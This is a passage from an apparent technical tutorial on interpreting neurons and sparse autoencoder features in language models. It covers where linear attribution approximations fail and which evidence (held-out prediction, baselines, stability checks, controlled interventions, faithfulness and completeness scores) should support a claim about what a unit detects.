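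In case studies of five SAE features in language models with one or two layers, the approximation was useful on inputs that strongly activate a feature. One feature fires mainly on a token made up of an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark. The product of n with the token embeddings was highest for this token, but it was also high for an unrelated Hindi character. Running the model confirmed that the feature also responds to the Hindi character, though less strongly. The feature's top examples had not shown this.

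The approximation failed in several ways:

- For a feature that fires on the ending of words like "don't", it suggested that attention hardly mattered. On one example, other tokens contributed only 0.34 in total. But replacing the attention output with that from a prompt where the feature was silent changed the feature's activation by 1.12.
- Some tokens with high scores did not activate the feature. When the researchers gradually moved a token's embedding towards that of "VERY", the feature's activation first rose, as predicted, then stopped rising and fell.
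- For a feature in the two-layer model, the gradients at the 24 most activating of 48 examples had an average cosine of 0.70 with each other. Their average cosine with the gradients at the other 24 was only 0.11. Predictions made from an input that didn't activate the feature were useless.
- For one feature, the approximation worked only if the gradient included the normalisation before the MLP. For two others, it worked better with the normalisation held fixed.

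A decomposition of n can therefore suggest why a feature fired on an input, but not which other inputs would activate it. It is least useful for inputs near the point where the feature starts to fire, and those inputs matter most for a claim about what the feature detects.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use a different linear version of the model. They fix the attention weights, the normalisation's denominator and the factor σ(g) at their values for the current input. Ordinary gradients would count the remaining product of g and u twice, once for each factor, so they halve the gradient there to make the contributions add up correctly. In the example with g = 2 and u = 3, each reading gets half of the 5.3.

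This is a convention for dividing the output between the two readings. It does not give the effect of removing either one, since setting g or u to zero would remove the whole output. Fixing σ(g) also changes the slope of the gate function g · σ(g). At g = 2, the true slope is 1.09, but with σ(g) fixed it is 0.88.

Arora and colleagues use the linear version only to choose neurons, then test the choice in the original model. On a subject-verb agreement task in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form. This result is strong evidence for the set as a whole, but it doesn't test any description of what a single neuron reads.

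### From responding to detecting

A positive contribution from "red" is weak evidence that a neuron is a red detector. If a layer had 16,000 neurons with random weights, about 8,000 would respond positively to "red". To detect red things, a neuron has to be active on most of them and inactive on most other inputs. A decomposition of one input can't establish either condition. A decomposition of the reading vector applies to more inputs, but it doesn't include how often the concepts occur or how strong they are when they do.

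Lists of labels also leave out how concepts relate to each other. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight", which doesn't show how the model connects the three. A red car next to a blue house and a blue car next to a red house could both give the labels "red", "blue", "car" and "house". A neuron that fires on only one of these scenes must depend on something the labels don't capture.

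What a neuron reads also doesn't determine what it writes. Gerstner and Schütze compared the reading and writing weights of gated neurons. In the early-middle layers of all 12 models, neurons more often add to the direction they read, while in later layers they tend more towards removing it. Two neurons could both read "review" while one makes the word more likely and the other suppresses it, so "review neuron" would be a misleading name for at least one of them.

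### What to report

A claim about a unit should come with five pieces of evidence in addition to the list of atoms.

1. The share of the pre-activation in the remainder. This is w·r divided by w·x, given together with the bias and the number of atoms. If w·x is close to zero, as for the neuron that reads ships in the harbor example, the ratio is meaningless. It is then better to compare w·r with how much the pre-activation normally varies between inputs.

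2. Prediction on held-out inputs. Someone who sees only the labels should be able to predict when the unit fires. The test inputs should include each concept alone, the concepts together, and inputs with none of them. Testing only on inputs that activate the unit would miss the difference between the thresholds in the table above.

3. A baseline. Random directions show how much of the fit is due to chance. For the labels, a good control is to repeat the prediction test with labels from another unit in the same layer. If these predict the unit's activity equally well, the original labels contain nothing specific to it.

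4. Stability. This means the resampling and perturbation checks described earlier, plus rerunning OMP on paraphrased inputs.

5. An intervention on the named atoms, with a control.

If we subtract cᵢdᵢ from x and hold the normalisation fixed, the pre-activation falls by exactly cᵢ(w·dᵢ). This follows from arithmetic even if the atom's label is wrong, so observing the drop proves nothing. Measuring the output after the nonlinearity is more informative, because it shows whether the unit still fires without the atom. To test the label, we have to change the input itself, for example by recoloring the balloon, and check whether the response changes as predicted.

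The two measures that Arora and colleagues use for sets of neurons also suit sets of atoms. Faithfulness is the share of the normal output that remains when everything outside the set takes its average value, and should be close to 1. Completeness is the share that remains when the set itself takes its average value, and should be close to 0. For the neuron with a threshold of 1, suppose the average contributions are zero. Keeping only "red" then gives no output, and neither does removing only "red", so faithfulness and completeness are both 0. These scores indicate that the neuron needs "red" but that "red" is not enough. With both atoms in the set, faithfulness is 1 and completeness is 0.

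Liu and Deng provide a good example of a control, although they tested what SAE features write, not what a unit reads. In two language models, they switched off features whose output directions pointed to a clear group of words. They compared each with a feature that had similar strength and was active at the same token, but had no such group. Switching off the feature with a clear word group changed the predicted word's score more in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls.

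A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one, because removing an imprecise direction leaves part of the concept behind.

*Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) also tests what the algorithm selects. It uses a variant of OMP to choose a few internal changes that should produce a desired effect, then applies them to the full nonlinear model and measures whether the effect occurs, whether other behavior stays the same, and how large the changes have to be. It tests the changes because the candidates overlap heavily, so the algorithm may not find the one correct set.
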